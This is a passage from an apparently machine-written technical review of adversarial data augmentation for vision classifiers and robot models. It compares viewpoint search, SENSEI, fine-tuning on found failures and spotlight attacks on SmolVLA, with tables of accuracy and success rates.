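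The classifiers, already trained on photographs, were then fine-tuned on a mix of one rendered view for every 32 photographs. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on bad views that the mixture search found for objects outside the training set.

| Training | ResNet-50: photographs | ResNet-50: bad views | ViT-B/16: photographs | ViT-B/16: bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
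| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With common viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| With ViewFool's search | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| With the mixture search | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Adversarial training scored 26 points higher than training on random viewpoints with ResNet-50 and 16 points higher with ViT-B/16, and it hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Training with the mixture scored about one point higher than training with ViewFool's single distribution in this test, and three to five points higher when the bad views came from ViewFool. Ruan and colleagues contrast these gains on new objects with earlier adversarial training by Alcorn and colleagues, which improved robustness only for the objects used in training.

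Random augmentation is a weak baseline here because it renders views without checking whether they are difficult for the classifier. The mixture search used more than 11,000 queries per object. A stronger baseline would render a few hundred random views of each object, keep the ten or twenty with the highest loss, and refresh them occasionally. It might close much of the gap, since more than half of all random views were bad for ResNet-50 in the ViewFool study.

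Gains were smaller on images that did not come from the same kind of search. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions, ResNet-50 scored 35.9% after ordinary training, 36.0% after training with random viewpoints and 37.4% after adversarial training. In videos of real objects, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for cameras and 3.2 for computers, but only 0.5 for shoes. The largest reported gain, from 11.8% to 75.5% for ViT-B/16 on the new ImageNet-V+ benchmark, overstates the effect on new objects because the benchmark shows all 1,000 objects in the collection, 900 of which were in the training set.

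Ruan and colleagues also measured robustness without a search, using randomized smoothing. This method averages the classifier's predictions over random camera shifts and calculates how far the camera can move before the averaged prediction might change. For ResNet-50, that distance rose from 0.105 to 0.150 in rescaled units on objects outside the training set. The improvement therefore extends beyond the views that the evolution strategy finds, but this test did not include classifiers trained on random viewpoints.

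### Searching first and fine-tuning afterwards

The alternative to spreading the search over training is to finish training, search for failures once, and fine-tune on them. The renderer then doesn't have to keep up with training, and the training software needs no changes. A 90-epoch run uses the equivalent of 270 forward passes per image. A single search with 100 queries per image adds 100, while repeating it every epoch would add 9,000.

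*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) describes DESIGNATE, a system that tests and retrains models that label every pixel of an image. It combines an evolutionary search over simulator settings with a generative network that makes the simulator's images look realistic. In two case studies, retraining on these images improved accuracy more than retraining on images from the other methods compared.

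*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes a search over simulated pictures of Mars that stores failures in an archive. To keep the failures varied, a new image that resembles a stored one replaces it only if the model does worse on the new image. Any image that is at least 70% sky is scored as harmless, so the search can't succeed by pointing the camera upwards.

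Gao and colleagues compared this approach with searching during training. They trained each classifier normally, then generated as many variants of each image as SENSEI had tried over its whole run (1,000 for a 100-epoch run). They added the most damaging variant of each image to the training set and trained for five more epochs. The table also includes random augmentation, averaged over the classifiers for each dataset.

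| Dataset | Random augmentation | Search, then fine-tuning | SENSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 73.3% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| IMDB | 71.6% | 70.2% | 81.8% |
| SVHN | 65.6% | 68.3% | 80.2% |

Fine-tuning afterwards was 10 to 27 points worse than SENSEI. On CIFAR-10 and the face data, it was also worse than random augmentation, which needs no scoring queries.

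Although the number of variants was equal, SENSEI's classifiers saw a new difficult variant of each image in nearly every epoch, while the fine-tuned ones saw a single variant for five epochs. That difference could explain much of the gap. A better offline method would keep ten or more failures per image, fine-tune for longer, and search again once the weights had changed. Madan and colleagues also searched only once for their training failures, and CMA-Search still found failures every time after retraining.

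Fine-tuning on failures also makes them unsuitable for testing, because the classifier may have memorized them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, therefore recommend measuring the improvement on a separate set of altered images. In their experiments with pixel changes, fine-tuning on failures chosen by loss, an established method, worked about as well as fine-tuning on failures chosen at random from the same pool. Their new selection rule, which favours failures whose neighbours the model also gets wrong in the same way, improved on random selection by 11% to 18%. This result matters for any archive of failures, because a classifier may learn less from isolated failures than from whole regions of them.

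### What developers asked for

Yokoyama, Onoue and Kikuchi (2020), in *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, tested augmentation methods at Fujitsu on the company's own pictures of graphical user interfaces. A method based on a genetic algorithm made an image classifier more robust than two random methods did. They then interviewed the developers, who needed augmentation to extend to other tasks and not to slow down training, because that slows down development.

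SENSEI does not easily meet the first requirement. In the experiments on skipping, the three classifiers took 5.6 to 6.0 times as long to train as with ordinary training when the threshold was zero, a setting that leaves almost nothing to skip. With a threshold of 0.001, they still took 3.0 to 5.2 times as long. Volpi and Murino's shared list comes much closer to what the developers wanted, since it adds 27% to the computation per epoch on CIFAR-10, but their longer training runs cancelled out that advantage.

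The second requirement is harder to meet for geometric changes than for changes in weather or light. Rotating an image for an object detector also means rotating its bounding boxes, while adding fog leaves them unchanged.

### Training results from 2025 and 2026

No published method from these years appears to use Bayesian optimization for the inner maximization while an image model trains. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* comes close, but it tunes the brightness and scale changes for a whole training set between rounds of retraining.

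Spreading such a search over epochs is possible in principle. The surrogate could take the epoch $t$ as an extra input, with a kernel such as

$$k(s,s')\,e^{-|t-t'|/\ell_t},$$

so that old scores gradually lose their influence. If $\ell_t$ is five epochs, a score from five epochs ago has a correlation of 0.37 with the current score at the same setting. Keeping ten epochs of ten queries each would leave only 100 scores to fit. But every image would still need a new fit in every epoch, so this design reduces the number of queries without removing the overhead of the surrogate.

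Researchers still use evolutionary methods around training, mostly to choose augmentations that help on average. *Composite Data Augmentations for Synthetic Image Detection Against Real-World Perturbations* (2025) used a genetic algorithm to choose augmentations for a detector of AI-generated pictures. Each candidate required training the detector for 23 epochs, so the researchers limited the search to eight generations of five candidates. *Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (2026) evolves trees of augmentations that include generative models, and also scores each tree by training a model with it and testing that model on held-out data. When there are few images, it repeats this on several splits of the data because the score from a single split is too noisy. Each query in both methods requires at least one full training run, and the search favours settings that improve the finished model, whereas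 the inner maximization looks for settings that make the current model perform worse.

Watanabe and colleagues start with the usual worst-case training objective for their robot models, with an inner maximization over saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. They judge that this maximization would take too much computation, so they replace it with one random draw from wide ranges. They use their spotlight search only for testing.

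The random draws worked well, provided the permitted set was right. At first, the team also varied the hue over the full colour circle. In simulation, a robot model trained this way succeeded about as often under the optimized spotlight as under normal light. But it had learned to ignore colour, and it did just as well with greyscale pictures on one group of tasks. The next table gives SmolVLA's success rates on a real robot arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed.

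| Training | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Changing the hue can turn a red ball blue while the instruction still asks for the red one, which makes the training label false. A stronger search over the same set of changes would have picked such cases more often and probably done more harm. Holding the hue constant removed the problem without extra computation.

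It is less certain that the defended models would withstand a new search. In simulated tests of the model trained with hue changes, the optimized spotlight did slightly less damage than random spotlights on two of the three groups of tasks. A search run against that model should have found a spotlight at least as damaging as the random ones, so the spotlight tested may have been optimized against the undefended model.

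A few searches during training would have been feasible. SmolVLA took about 114 hours to train in simulation, and one spotlight search took 4 to 14 hours. Searching at three points would add 11% to 37% to the training time, and the worst lights could go into a shared list like that of Volpi and Murino. The team would also have to render the recorded demonstrations again under each new light, because the robot learns from those pictures.
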